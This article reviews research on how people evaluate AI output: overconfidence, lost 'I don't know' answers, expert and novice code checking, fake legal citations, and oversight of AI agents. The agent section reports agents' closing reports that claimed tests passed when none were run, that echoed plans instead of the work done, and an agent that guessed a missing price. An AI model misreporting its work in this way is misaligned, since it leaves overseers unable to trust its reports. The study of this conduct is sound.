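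Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. Higher confidence in the AI was associated with less critical thinking, and higher confidence in oneself with more, after the researchers controlled for task type and participants' age, gender, occupation, general trust in AI and tendency to reflect on their work. People who were confident in the AI also tended to say that critical thinking took less effort when they used it. Those who were confident in their own skills tended to say it took more, particularly when they evaluated and applied the AI's answers.

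In this survey, "critical thinking" covered much more than verification. One teacher generated a picture for a lesson on hand washing, noticed that it had no soap dispensers, and tried again with a different prompt. Other participants counted setting a clear goal before opening the tool as critical thinking. Only 23 of the 319 participants described checking the sources an AI had cited.

Self-reports also can't show whether the thinking helped. A participant who answered "yes" may have missed every error, or there may have been none to find. Before asking, Lee and colleagues showed participants examples of critical thinking, such as verifying a snippet of code, and these examples may have led some to remember or claim more of it. People who are confident in their skills may also be more inclined to see themselves as diligent.

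The direction of cause is also unclear. Confidence in the AI may make people check less, but checking many answers and finding them correct may also make people confident. The survey did not measure how accurate the AI was on each task, so some participants may have been right to scrutinise it less. It also did not test participants' skill. A confident beginner and a confident specialist could give the same rating, so the link with self-confidence is not evidence that domain experts think more critically. Some participants said they found it hard to improve the AI's answers in unfamiliar fields, which suggests that novices may lack the ability to scrutinise an answer even when they want to.

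### Estimating one's own score

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, compared people's estimates of their scores with their actual scores. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had ChatGPT-4o on the screen beside the problems and had to consult it at least once on each. They rated their confidence in each answer and estimated their total score at the end. They also estimated what ChatGPT would have scored alone and what they would have scored without it.

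| Score out of 20 | Actual average | Participants' average estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants using ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| People without AI | 9.5 | 11.6 |

The actual score without AI comes from an earlier study of 3,543 other people, so the comparison in the last row is rougher than the others.

Participants overestimated their own scores by 3.5 points and ChatGPT's by about 4. Their overconfidence in themselves may come largely from overconfidence in ChatGPT, because anyone who submits its answers will overestimate their own score by as much as they overestimate ChatGPT's. About 59% of participants described relying on ChatGPT heavily, often by copying in the question and accepting the reply.

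Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong, averaging 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. Individual scores for metacognitive sensitivity peaked at around 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Steyvers and colleagues found similar scores when people judged a model's answers.

#### Why the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared

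In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people with little skill overestimate themselves most. The usual explanation, which *Knowing About Knowing* calls a dual burden, is that people who lack the skill to do a task well also lack the skill to judge their own performance. Highly skilled people often underestimate themselves slightly. If this pattern carried over to AI advice, novices would be more likely than experts to reject a good correction.

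Fernandes and colleagues fitted a model to their own data and to the earlier study without AI. It predicts the share of problems that a person thinks they solved:

Estimated share correct = Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ)

Here θ is the person's skill, and Φ converts the result into a proportion between 0 and 1. The bias b raises everyone's estimate. A noise term σ above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle, raising those of weak performers and lowering those of strong ones. The Dunning-Kruger effect requires both a positive b and a σ above 1.

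Without AI, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. With AI, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01. Putting these values into the formula gives the following estimates for a weak and a strong performer:

| Actual score out of 20 | Estimate without AI | Estimate with AI |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 18.0 |

Without AI, weak performers overestimate their scores and strong performers underestimate theirs. With AI, both groups overestimate. Weak performers still overestimate by more points, because strong performers already score close to the maximum.

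The real scores show the same pattern. The 110 lowest scorers overestimated themselves by 4.5 points and the 22 highest by 1.7. In the model, a bias that all participants shared accounts for this pattern, though on a simple chart it would look like the Dunning-Kruger effect.

This is weak evidence about experts because the AI left little difference in participants' performance. More than half scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. Their scores also depended heavily on ChatGPT's answers, so a high score was not a sign of skill in logic. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they were doing.

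A second experiment with 452 people replicated the findings, according to the published abstract in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* adds that half the participants worked without AI and that the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment. These details must describe the second experiment, since everyone in the first used ChatGPT.

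People who use AI can still underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. The group without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions on average, and the group with ordinary AI assistance by 0.53. The study's five groups showed no statistically significant differences in these errors or in metacognitive sensitivity.

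### AI literacy and willingness to use AI

Fernandes and colleagues found the link, mentioned earlier, between technical knowledge of AI and poor self-assessment. They measured AI literacy with a questionnaire in which people rated their own technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. Only technical understanding was significantly related to overestimation, with a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. People who rate their knowledge of AI generously may simply rate their test performance generously too.

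Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate their own knowledge. Across seven studies, people with lower scores were generally more willing to use AI. In a survey of 1,006 people chosen to represent the US population, those who answered ten more questions correctly on a 25-question test rated their preference for AI over a human about one point lower, on average, on a seven-point scale. In another study, people with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

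Most people expect the opposite. When Tully and colleagues asked 36 senior executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

Lower scorers rated AI as less capable and feared it more, but it also seemed more magical to them and inspired more awe. Tully and colleagues argue that this sense of magic arises when an AI does something that seems to need a human quality such as humour or emotion. People who know how AI works can see how it might produce a joke without having a sense of humour, so the result impresses them less.

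Another experiment supports this explanation. Participants considered either ten tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, or ten that did not, such as checking the facts and sources in a news story. People with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI for the first kind of task, and people with higher AI literacy were more willing to use it for the second.

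Fernandes and colleagues' result is compatible with this. Someone can be reluctant to let an AI write a poem and still overestimate how well they did on a logic test with its help. People also readily attribute logical ability to machines, so the test resembles the tasks for which Tully and colleagues found that AI-literate people were more willing to use AI. If those people also expect more of ChatGPT, they may expect a higher score for themselves when they use it.

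Neither set of studies tested whether AI literacy helps people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. People who are willing to use AI don't necessarily rely on it well, and a person who misjudges their total score may still recognise some of the AI's mistakes. The results give reason to doubt that general knowledge of AI corrects people's self-assessments, but they don't show that this knowledge makes people rely on AI badly.

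### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In ordinary life, people can often decline to answer, so they have to decide whether their own answer or the AI's is good enough to give, as well as which is better. If a correct answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one costs 10 cents, answering earns money on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone whose own answer has a 30% chance of being right, and whose AI's answer has a 40% chance, should say "I don't know".

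*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this decision with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. In the first four experiments participants could ask for the AI's answer, and in the fifth it appeared automatically. The last three experiments also tested the effect of payment, using the 10-cent rule above.

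| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI | Correct with AI and payment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1a | 36% → 6% | | |
| 1b | 44% → 3% | | |
| 2 | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | 16% |
| 4 | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | 14% |

The Next Web's figures, cited earlier, come from different experiments. The "I don't know" rates are from experiment 1b, while the fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% is for the unpaid groups in the last three experiments combined.

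People with access to AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have displaced some correct answers they would otherwise have given, as well as replacing blank answers with wrong ones.

Only experiment 2 measured confidence. Without AI or payment, participants were 30% confident on average and 28% correct, so they had a good idea of how little they knew. With AI, they were 76% confident and 10% correct.

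When AI was available, payment raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, but people with AI still did much worse than those without it. Paid participants also asked for the AI's answer less often, and overrode it more often when it appeared automatically. "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% in experiment 3 and from 1% to 7% in experiment 4, but hardly changed in experiment 2 (1% to 2%), where the researchers had explained the payment only once.

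Under the payment rule, the average paid participant in experiment 4 would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions with AI, compared with about 4 cents without it. With AI, paid participants left only 7% of questions unanswered and got 79% wrong.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants didn't know how unreliable it was. Someone who believed it got 80% of film questions right had good reason to use its answer, with or without payment. Their mistake was to overestimate the AI's accuracy on this kind of question. The study did not test what happens when the advice is usually correct, when fewer "I don't know" answers could be an improvement. The newer models they checked, including GPT-5.5, often got most of the questions right, and the only questions that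 all of them got wrong were the hardest.

The participants were not experts in these details, and the researchers did not compare people by their knowledge of film. The experiments therefore describe novices, who have no firm answer to compare with the AI's. Someone who clearly remembered the uniform could have recognised the error, though a wrong memory might have led them to reject a correct answer just as confidently.

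## How experts and novices check AI output, and why checks are skipped

People who don't know an answer can still catch an AI's mistake by comparing its answer with something else. Participants in the film-quiz experiments had nothing to compare the AI's answers with, but a copy of *Bend It Like Beckham* would have let them check the colour of the uniform. At work, people can usually check an AI's output in several ways, from checks that take seconds and reveal only crude errors to checks that take an hour and depend on years of training.

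### What each kind of check can reveal

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example of an AI misunderstanding a question. An analyst at an online shop wants to know how many different products customers bought in November and later returned. He asks an AI how many "items" came back. The AI writes and runs code that counts the units returned, and answers 5. The correct number of products is 2.

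| Question | Errors it can reveal | Result for the answer "5" | Domain expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it read well? | Garbled or contradictory text | Passes | None |
| Does it run? | Crashes, missing files | Passes | None |
| Does the result make sense? | Impossible or unlikely values | Passes, because five returns is plausible | Some, to know what is normal |
| Was the method right? | A wrong step behind a plausible result | Fails, because the code adds up quantities | A lot |
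| Does an independent source or test agree? | Any error that changes the result in the cases tested | Fails, because a count by hand gives 2 | Little to look something up, more to design a test |

Users can verify AI-written code by running it, and a novice can do this as well as an expert, but a successful run shows only that the computer could carry out the instructions. Output that reads well still needs to be verified.

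Domain expertise starts to matter when people check whether a result makes sense. Gu and colleagues observed analysts questioning a result of 2,800 flights in a day and an answer that treated *Jurassic World* as a Bollywood film. Most people would catch the film error, but judging the flight count requires a rough idea of how many flights to expect.

Judging the method takes the most expertise, because the person has to know which steps the question requires and then follow the steps the AI took. Knowledge of the subject can partly make up for weak programming. One analyst who was not very comfortable with Python used the comments in the code to translate it into familiar operations, and noticed that the code did not match the goal of the analysis.

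Comparing an AI's output with another source can reveal errors that the other checks miss, but only if that source is independent of the AI. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish outside evidence, such as a hand calculation or a colleague's review, from checks that stay within the exchange between the person and the AI, such as asking it to explain its own code. One analyst in Gu and colleagues' study used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, then accepted a wrong answer because it matched. Tests can also miss errors in cases they don't include. In another task, the AI overlooked products listed under "Nivea Men", and a test using only products listed under "Nivea" would not have shown the mistake.

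### What people say they check

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who do "vibe coding", which means describing the software they want in ordinary language, judging the result mainly by running it, and asking the AI for changes. The participants were 54 non-developers with no formal programming training, 54 novices who had taken courses or built small projects, and 54 professionals.

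Professionals, novices and non-developers saw similar problems with AI-generated code and agreed that it was useful for prototypes but often flawed. They differed in how often they checked it before use. About 45% of professionals said they always did, novices most commonly answered "often", and only non-developers reported never checking.

Other answers in the same survey weaken this contrast. The groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that they ran code without checking it first, tested or reviewed it carefully, or trusted code they didn't fully understand. They differed more clearly in what they did after something went wrong. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of debugging the code themselves, and more likely than either of the other groups to give up because they couldn't understand the code. They knew that AI-written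 code could be faulty but often had no way to find the fault.

Fawzy and colleagues then controlled for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they spent on it, and how many hours they spent coding without it. The group people belonged to no longer significantly predicted how often they checked, but their hours of independent coding did. Each step up the scale of hours was associated with 15% higher odds of reporting more frequent checking. This suggests that programming practice matters more than job title, but the evidence is not conclusive because independent coding is part of what makes someone a professional and the estimate for professionals was imprecise.

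O'Brien and colleagues found much less difference between experienced and inexperienced programmers. They asked scientists who write code to describe one recent task they had done with AI and how they decided whether the output was acceptable. Of the 527 accounts, 506 contained enough detail to classify. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because many scientists mentioned several checks.

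| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---:|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |
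| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Compared with another AI | 0.4% |

Scientists with more years of programming experience did not report noticeably different checks, or more of them. Checks differed more by task. In 56 of the 100 accounts about making a plot, the scientist looked at the plot, which may be enough for a change of colour. In 31 of the 88 accounts about debugging, the scientist checked only by running the code. Running it can show that an error message has gone away, but the repair may also have changed a calculation that was correct before.

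More experienced programmers were somewhat more confident in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. But this confidence was not reliably related to which checks people reported or how many. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI (a correlation of 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task alone (0.30). So a supervisor who asks whether someone is sure about AI-written code will learn little about how they checked it.

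#### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The clearest contrasts in Fawzy and colleagues' study involved non-developers, whereas the scientists in O'Brien and colleagues' study all wrote code, had a median of six years' experience, and mostly programmed every week. Fawzy and colleagues' novices and professionals did not differ significantly on the two debugging questions. Both studies therefore fit the idea that learning to program at all changes how people check AI output, and that further experience changes it less.

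The two studies also asked different questions, with Fawzy and colleagues asking how often people check and O'Brien and colleagues asking how they had checked on one occasion. A professional who runs every program once and one who writes a full set of tests could both truthfully answer "always" when asked how often they check.

Self-reports may distort both results. Professionals know they are supposed to check, so they may overstate how often they do. People may also leave checks out of a short account, and O'Brien and colleagues counted only what a scientist explicitly mentioned. About 29% of the scientists said they regularly used unit tests, which automatically check small parts of a program, yet only 3% of accounts mentioned automated tests of any kind. Some people probably forgot to mention them, and others may have thought a few lines of plotting code weren't worth testing.

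Different stakes could also explain part of the gap in the vibe-coding survey. About 69% of professionals used vibe coding for work, compared with 28% of non-developers, who used it mostly for hobbies and personal projects, where mistakes usually do less harm. Neither study measured how many errors people's checks found, so they cannot show whether experts check more effectively.

### What observers have seen

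Gu and colleagues avoided some of the problems of self-report by watching 22 professional analysts at work. The analysts carried out 52 reviews of AI-generated analyses, 39 of which contained errors. In 41 reviews, they first worked out what the AI had done, usually from its explanation or code. When they noticed a possible problem, they often looked at the data to see whether the numbers made sense.

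In 18 of the reviews, the recordings never show the analyst noticing a problem. Only 13 of the analyses were correct, so at least five faulty ones apparently raised no suspicion. This happened even though the researchers had warned the analysts about possible mistakes, given them a faulty example to practise on, and let them work at their own pace. People with a deadline and no warning would probably do worse.

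Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023), in *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want*, observed beginners using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types and inserts it when they press Tab. O'Brien and colleagues summarise the study as showing that beginners accepted code without validating it. They also cite a study in which novices struggled to understand AI-written code even when it was correct. A beginner, then, takes longer than an expert to read the code carefully and is less likely to find a mistake by doing so.

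These observations predate coding agents, which can run and test their own code. They are still useful evidence about people, because a beginner who can't understand a program may not understand its tests either.

### When a check is worth its cost

Even careful people sometimes skip checks. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026), the plan for an interview study, points out that reading code takes time and effort, and that careful evaluation can use up the time the AI saved. Deadlines and rising expectations of productivity add to the pressure. One scientist in O'Brien and colleagues' study admitted to reading the code less and simply running it more as a project grew longer and more complicated.

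A check saves more than it costs, on average, when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 10% of its outputs, and each error that gets through adds 300 minutes of work. An expert needs 10 minutes to check an output and catches 80% of errors, while a novice needs 30 minutes and catches 30%.

| | Expert, 10% errors | Novice, 10% errors | Expert, 2% errors | Novice, 2% errors |
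|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time saved by catching errors | 24 min | 9 min | 4.8 min | 1.8 min |
| Time spent checking | 10 min | 30 min | 10 min | 30 min |
| Net gain or loss | +14 min | −21 min | −5.2 min | −28.2 min |
| Loss above which checking pays | 125 min | 1,000 min | 625 min | 5,000 min |

At a 10% error rate, the expert should check every output, but the novice should not use this check. Even if the novice is just as conscientious, each of their checks takes three times as long and finds less than half as many errors. Telling the novice to be more careful would waste time unless the extra care made the check more effective.

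The novice may do better to skip the 30-minute check and run the code on a tiny file whose correct result they already know. If this test takes 3 minutes and catches 20% of errors, it saves 6 minutes on average. Some scientists in O'Brien and colleagues' study did much the same, including one who created two small data files with easily determined answers. A novice may need help to think of such a test, but needs little expertise to read the result.

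If the error rate falls to 2%, the expert's check no longer saves time unless an error would waste more than 625 minutes. An expert who stopped checking would let through two errors per 100 outputs, the same number as before, when the old AI made 10 and the expert caught eight.

The calculation holds only if people know the error rate and bear the loss themselves. They may overestimate the AI's reliability, or save their own time while a client, patient or colleague bears the loss. An average also hides rare disasters. A 2% error rate may be acceptable in a draft that someone else will edit, but not in a drug dose, where one mistake could do far more harm than losing 625 minutes of work.

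### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers are a good test of whether people who can check AI output actually do. When an AI cites a court decision, anyone, lawyer or not, can look it up for free. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, lists ways to catch each kind of AI error in legal work. A lookup tool shows whether a case exists. Reading the case carefully shows whether it supports the argument, and a citator, which tracks later decisions, shows whether another court has overturned it. Only a lawyer who knows both the client and the case can spot an argument that quietly harms the client.

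Invented cases are therefore the easiest of these errors to catch, yet lawyers keep submitting them. Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, most of them fake citations. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, though the latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions.

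In October, Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 cases among the database's US entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

Lawyers account for about 40% of the US cases, but this does not show that they check more often than people without legal training, because nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed. The figures do show that some lawyers do not check whether citations are real, even though this requires almost no legal training.

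#### Who the lawyers were

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, with court orders issued between June 2023 and October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Small firms are common in the US, so their share of the cases does not by itself mean their lawyers are more careless. But Pfefferkorn notes that such lawyers often have heavy caseloads and little support, which makes AI more attractive and leaves less time to check its output.

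In many of these cases, the lawyers did not understand that AI tools can produce inaccurate results, despite their legal expertise. In terms of the formula, they assumed an error rate close to zero, so any check seemed a waste of time.

Other lawyers may trust a product because it comes from a legal publisher. Vaquill AI describes a 2026 case, *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer used CoCounsel, a tool made for the legal profession. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers. AEI reports that the court also said lawyers must verify their citations whatever tools they use.

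Checks can also fail when several people share responsibility. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules, but fined only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

Some people may not think of themselves as using AI. A blog post, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary case in court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. A lawyer who would check a chatbot's answer might be less wary of text at the top of a page of search results.

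AI can invent evidence as well as citations. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports a case in which ChatGPT made up police testimony. A citation checker would not catch that, but the lawyer could have compared the brief with the trial record.

#### Whether checking paid

Courts have punished lawyers who skip these checks, but the fines are often small. The Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500. It concluded that she had used AI to draft much or all of a brief, failed to verify it, and not been forthcoming when the court asked about it. In Vaquill AI's analysis, the median payment was $3,000 among the 158 US entries involving lawyers that recorded a payment of more than a dollar.

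Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour, so a typical court-ordered payment of $3,000 equals 10 hours' income, or 600 minutes of work. Suppose also that a brief contains 20 citations and each takes a minute to look up. If 2% of such briefs contain an invented case and the lookup catches it 95% of the time, checking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.95 × 600 = 11.4 minutes per brief but takes 20. A lawyer who considered only the typical payment might conclude that checking wasn't worthwhile, especially since a court imposes the payment only if somebody notices the fake.

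That calculation leaves out most of the harm. A false citation can damage the client's case and the lawyer's reputation, and it wastes the time of the judge and the opposing lawyers. The payment can also be far larger than the median, and in one US case it was $110,204. The Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. If the full loss is 3,000 minutes, checking saves 57 minutes per brief, nearly three times as long as the check takes.

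Larger fines would bring the lawyer's loss closer to the full loss, but they would not help someone who believes the AI never invents cases. In the film-quiz experiments, for example, paying people for accuracy only partly repaired the damage. Making the check quicker may work better. Hicks describes a service that developers can use to check every citation in a brief at once against a collection of more than 18 million. If such a check took two minutes, it would be worthwhile even for a lawyer who considered only the typical payment.

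### Why rare errors are missed more often

People tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. It matters for the formula above because the expert who catches 80% of errors at a 10% error rate may not catch 80% at a 2% rate. If the share fell to 40%, the check would save only 2.4 minutes, and it would be worthwhile only if an error wasted more than 1,250 minutes.

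Part of the effect would appear even in a perfectly rational reviewer. Suppose that each answer gives a reviewer some feeling of doubt, which is stronger on average for wrong answers, and that the reviewer investigates when the doubt passes a threshold. If the AI is usually right, most doubts turn out to be false alarms, so the reviewer should demand a stronger one before acting. When missing an error costs as much as investigating a correct answer, the best threshold is:

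threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d′

Here p is the AI's error rate, ln is the natural logarithm, and d′ is the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, which is higher for people who are better at telling wrong answers from right ones. The threshold is measured in standard deviations above the average doubt that a correct answer provokes. The table shows the share of errors that an expert with a d′ of 3 and a novice with a d′ of 1 would investigate.

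| AI's error rate | Errors the expert investigates | Errors the novice investigates |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 93% | 69% |
| 10% | 78% | 4% |
| 2% | 58% | less than 0.1% |

When errors are rare, the expert's doubts are still informative enough to act on, but the novice's are wrong so often that the best policy is to ignore nearly all of them. Neither reviewer has become less skilled or attentive. Higher stakes justify more checking. If missing an error is ten times as bad as investigating needlessly, then at a 2% error rate the expert should investigate 83% of errors and the novice 14%.

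The model applies to people who check only when something seems wrong, not to those who make the same check every time. A lawyer who looks up every citation should find one fake among 500 about as reliably as one among 50, as long as the lawyer keeps up the habit. Such a routine may help novices most, because their doubts are the least reliable sign of an error.

The complacency described earlier also makes it hard to keep to the routine, even for professionals. People also get little practice at spotting errors when errors are rare. Someone who reviews ten outputs a day will see about one error a day at a 10% error rate, but only about one a week at 2%. They will be slower to learn what the AI's errors look like, and each week of correct answers will make checking seem less necessary.

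The errors that remain may also be harder to find. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cases were real and the arguments looked like ordinary legal writing, so looking up the citations would not have exposed the problem. A lawyer who checks as carefully as before could therefore catch a smaller share of errors than when the AI was inventing cases.

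Surveys and counts of court cases cannot separate this from a decline in vigilance. An experiment could do so by planting the same errors in experts' and novices' work at different rates and comparing how many each group finds.

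## Supervising AI agents

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at its work. Its supervisor then has to judge a finished product, such as a program or a spreadsheet, and a long record of how the agent made it, whereas someone checking a chatbot has only its answer to judge. Most agents also write a short closing report, which is much quicker to read than the record.

### What the closing report leaves out

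Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' closing reports with automatic logs of what the agents did in 5,851 real coding sessions. The typical session contained 59 actions, such as opening a file or running a command, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, because a complete report would be as long as the log. But reports were almost equally thin whether or not the developer later had to change the agent's code, so a thin report was little help in predicting which code would need changes.

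Some of the agents' claims matched no action they had taken. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about how common this is, because the model they used to match claims with actions often gave different results from a human reader. They also found that when an agent departed from its original plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the work, so comparing the report with the plan is a poor way to check what the agent did.

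Small risks of a mistake also add up over a long task. If each of 59 actions has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁹, or about 45%. A reviewer who inspects five of them at random has only about an 8% chance of seeing any particular mistake.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only three of the participants involved noticed. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the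 agent's process looked reasonable. All the participants knew something about agents, and none of the studies compared experts with novices.

### A prediction task with no right answers

Ma and colleagues' study of 20 professionals does make that comparison. The researchers gave every participant the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a hiring test for data scientists, in which applicants had several days and no AI. Participants had to produce a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation.

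The data described employees' working habits but had no column recording who had left. A prediction model needs that column, called the label, because it learns by comparing its predictions with it. According to the instructions, the label was missing and participants would have to construct or simulate one. When the researchers gave the agent only these instructions, it made up a label from the same columns it then used to predict it. This is label leakage, in which a model's inputs reveal the answer it should predict.

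Suppose the agent decides that anyone who works more than 10 hours a week outside office hours has "left":

| Employee | Hours outside office time | Invented label | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| B | 12 | Left | Left | Left |
| C | 4 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| D | 2 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

The hours are one of the model's inputs, so it only has to relearn the 10-hour rule. Its predictions match the invented label every time, and the notebook shows 100% accuracy. But they are right for only two of the four real people, which is no better than chance. The real data had no final column, so nobody could calculate this second figure.

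A novice who checks that the code runs and the accuracy is high will find nothing wrong. An expert should be suspicious of high accuracy, because resignations are hard to predict, and should ask where the label came from. One sounder approach, which Ma and colleagues accepted, is to predict a later week's label from earlier weeks' data. The notebook should still include a note that only real records of departures could show whether the model works.

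### What the experts and novices produced

The researchers graded each notebook for completeness and validity. They also assessed whether participants understood their own work, including what the label and inputs were and whether the model had a leakage problem.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Fully run pipeline with example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
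| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Trained models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Could not say whether the data had a real label | 3 of 8 | 5 of 12 |

Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, so, given the group's average, the other five must have averaged about 82%. No novice scored above 60%. The experts with low scores had delegated heavily. One, a data scientist with more than 10 years in the role, told the researchers, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." He divided the work among three subagents, chose not to look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result, so he could not use his expertise to spot errors.

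None of the 11 people whose models had label leakage noticed it. The only two participants who recognised or deliberately avoided the problem were data scientists. Some novices used AI to check the AI's work. One had agents criticise each other, and another asked the agent whether the notebook met all the requirements. Both submitted complete notebooks without catching the leakage.

Participants also missed errors when they worked without AI. In a later exercise, they criticised a flawed analysis that the researchers had prepared. About 70% objected to its plan to leave out people who didn't use a product. But nobody noticed that the analysis included an explanation of what a negative correlation would mean, although its results showed correlations close to zero. To catch this, they had to compare the text with the numbers, as a reviewer of an agent's notebook must also do.

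#### Finishing the work and understanding it

The seven participants with the best understanding submitted notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the 11 with less understanding. One data scientist answered every question about the work correctly but finished only an eighth of the notebook. Two designers submitted complete notebooks and scored zero for understanding.

The time limit probably caused much of this trade-off, since an expert with several days could have both explored the data and finished the notebook. The scoring also contributed, because a notebook could count as complete even if its model was circular. Handing everything over to an agent does not always get more done. *Agentic Much?* (2026) cites an earlier study of 19 developers in which those who delegated a whole task to an agent succeeded less often than those who split it into parts.

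Participants who had reported more trust in delegating to AI were more confident in their final output (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. The participant with the least trust, a designer, still relied on the agent because she didn't know how to do the task. She rated her confidence in the result at 1 out of 5, which was reasonable given that her notebook scored 38% for validity.

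Novices also tended to overestimate how involved they would be. Before the task, participants rated on a five-point scale how much human involvement agents need in their usual work, and the researchers later rated each session on the same scale. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than their answers implied, and none were more involved. Ma and colleagues describe the experts as calibrated or inclined to underestimate their involvement, because the average gap between the two ratings was close to zero. But three of the eight experts overestimated their involvement and the other five underestimated it. The comparison is also imperfect because the question was about usual work and this task was unfamiliar.

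#### How far to trust these results

The study included only 20people, all from one company, so the differences between experts and novices are uncertain. A rough test on the average understanding scores gives a p-value of about 0.1, which is weak evidence of a real difference. If one more expert had finished, the experts' completion rate would have risen from 25% to 38%.

The self-rated expertise score also counts how often people use AI for data science. Some "experts" may therefore have scored highly partly because they were used to delegating this work to AI, which could help explain the zeros. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. The label leakage result depends less on how they divided the groups, since most of the trained models had the leakage and almost nobody noticed it.

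### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

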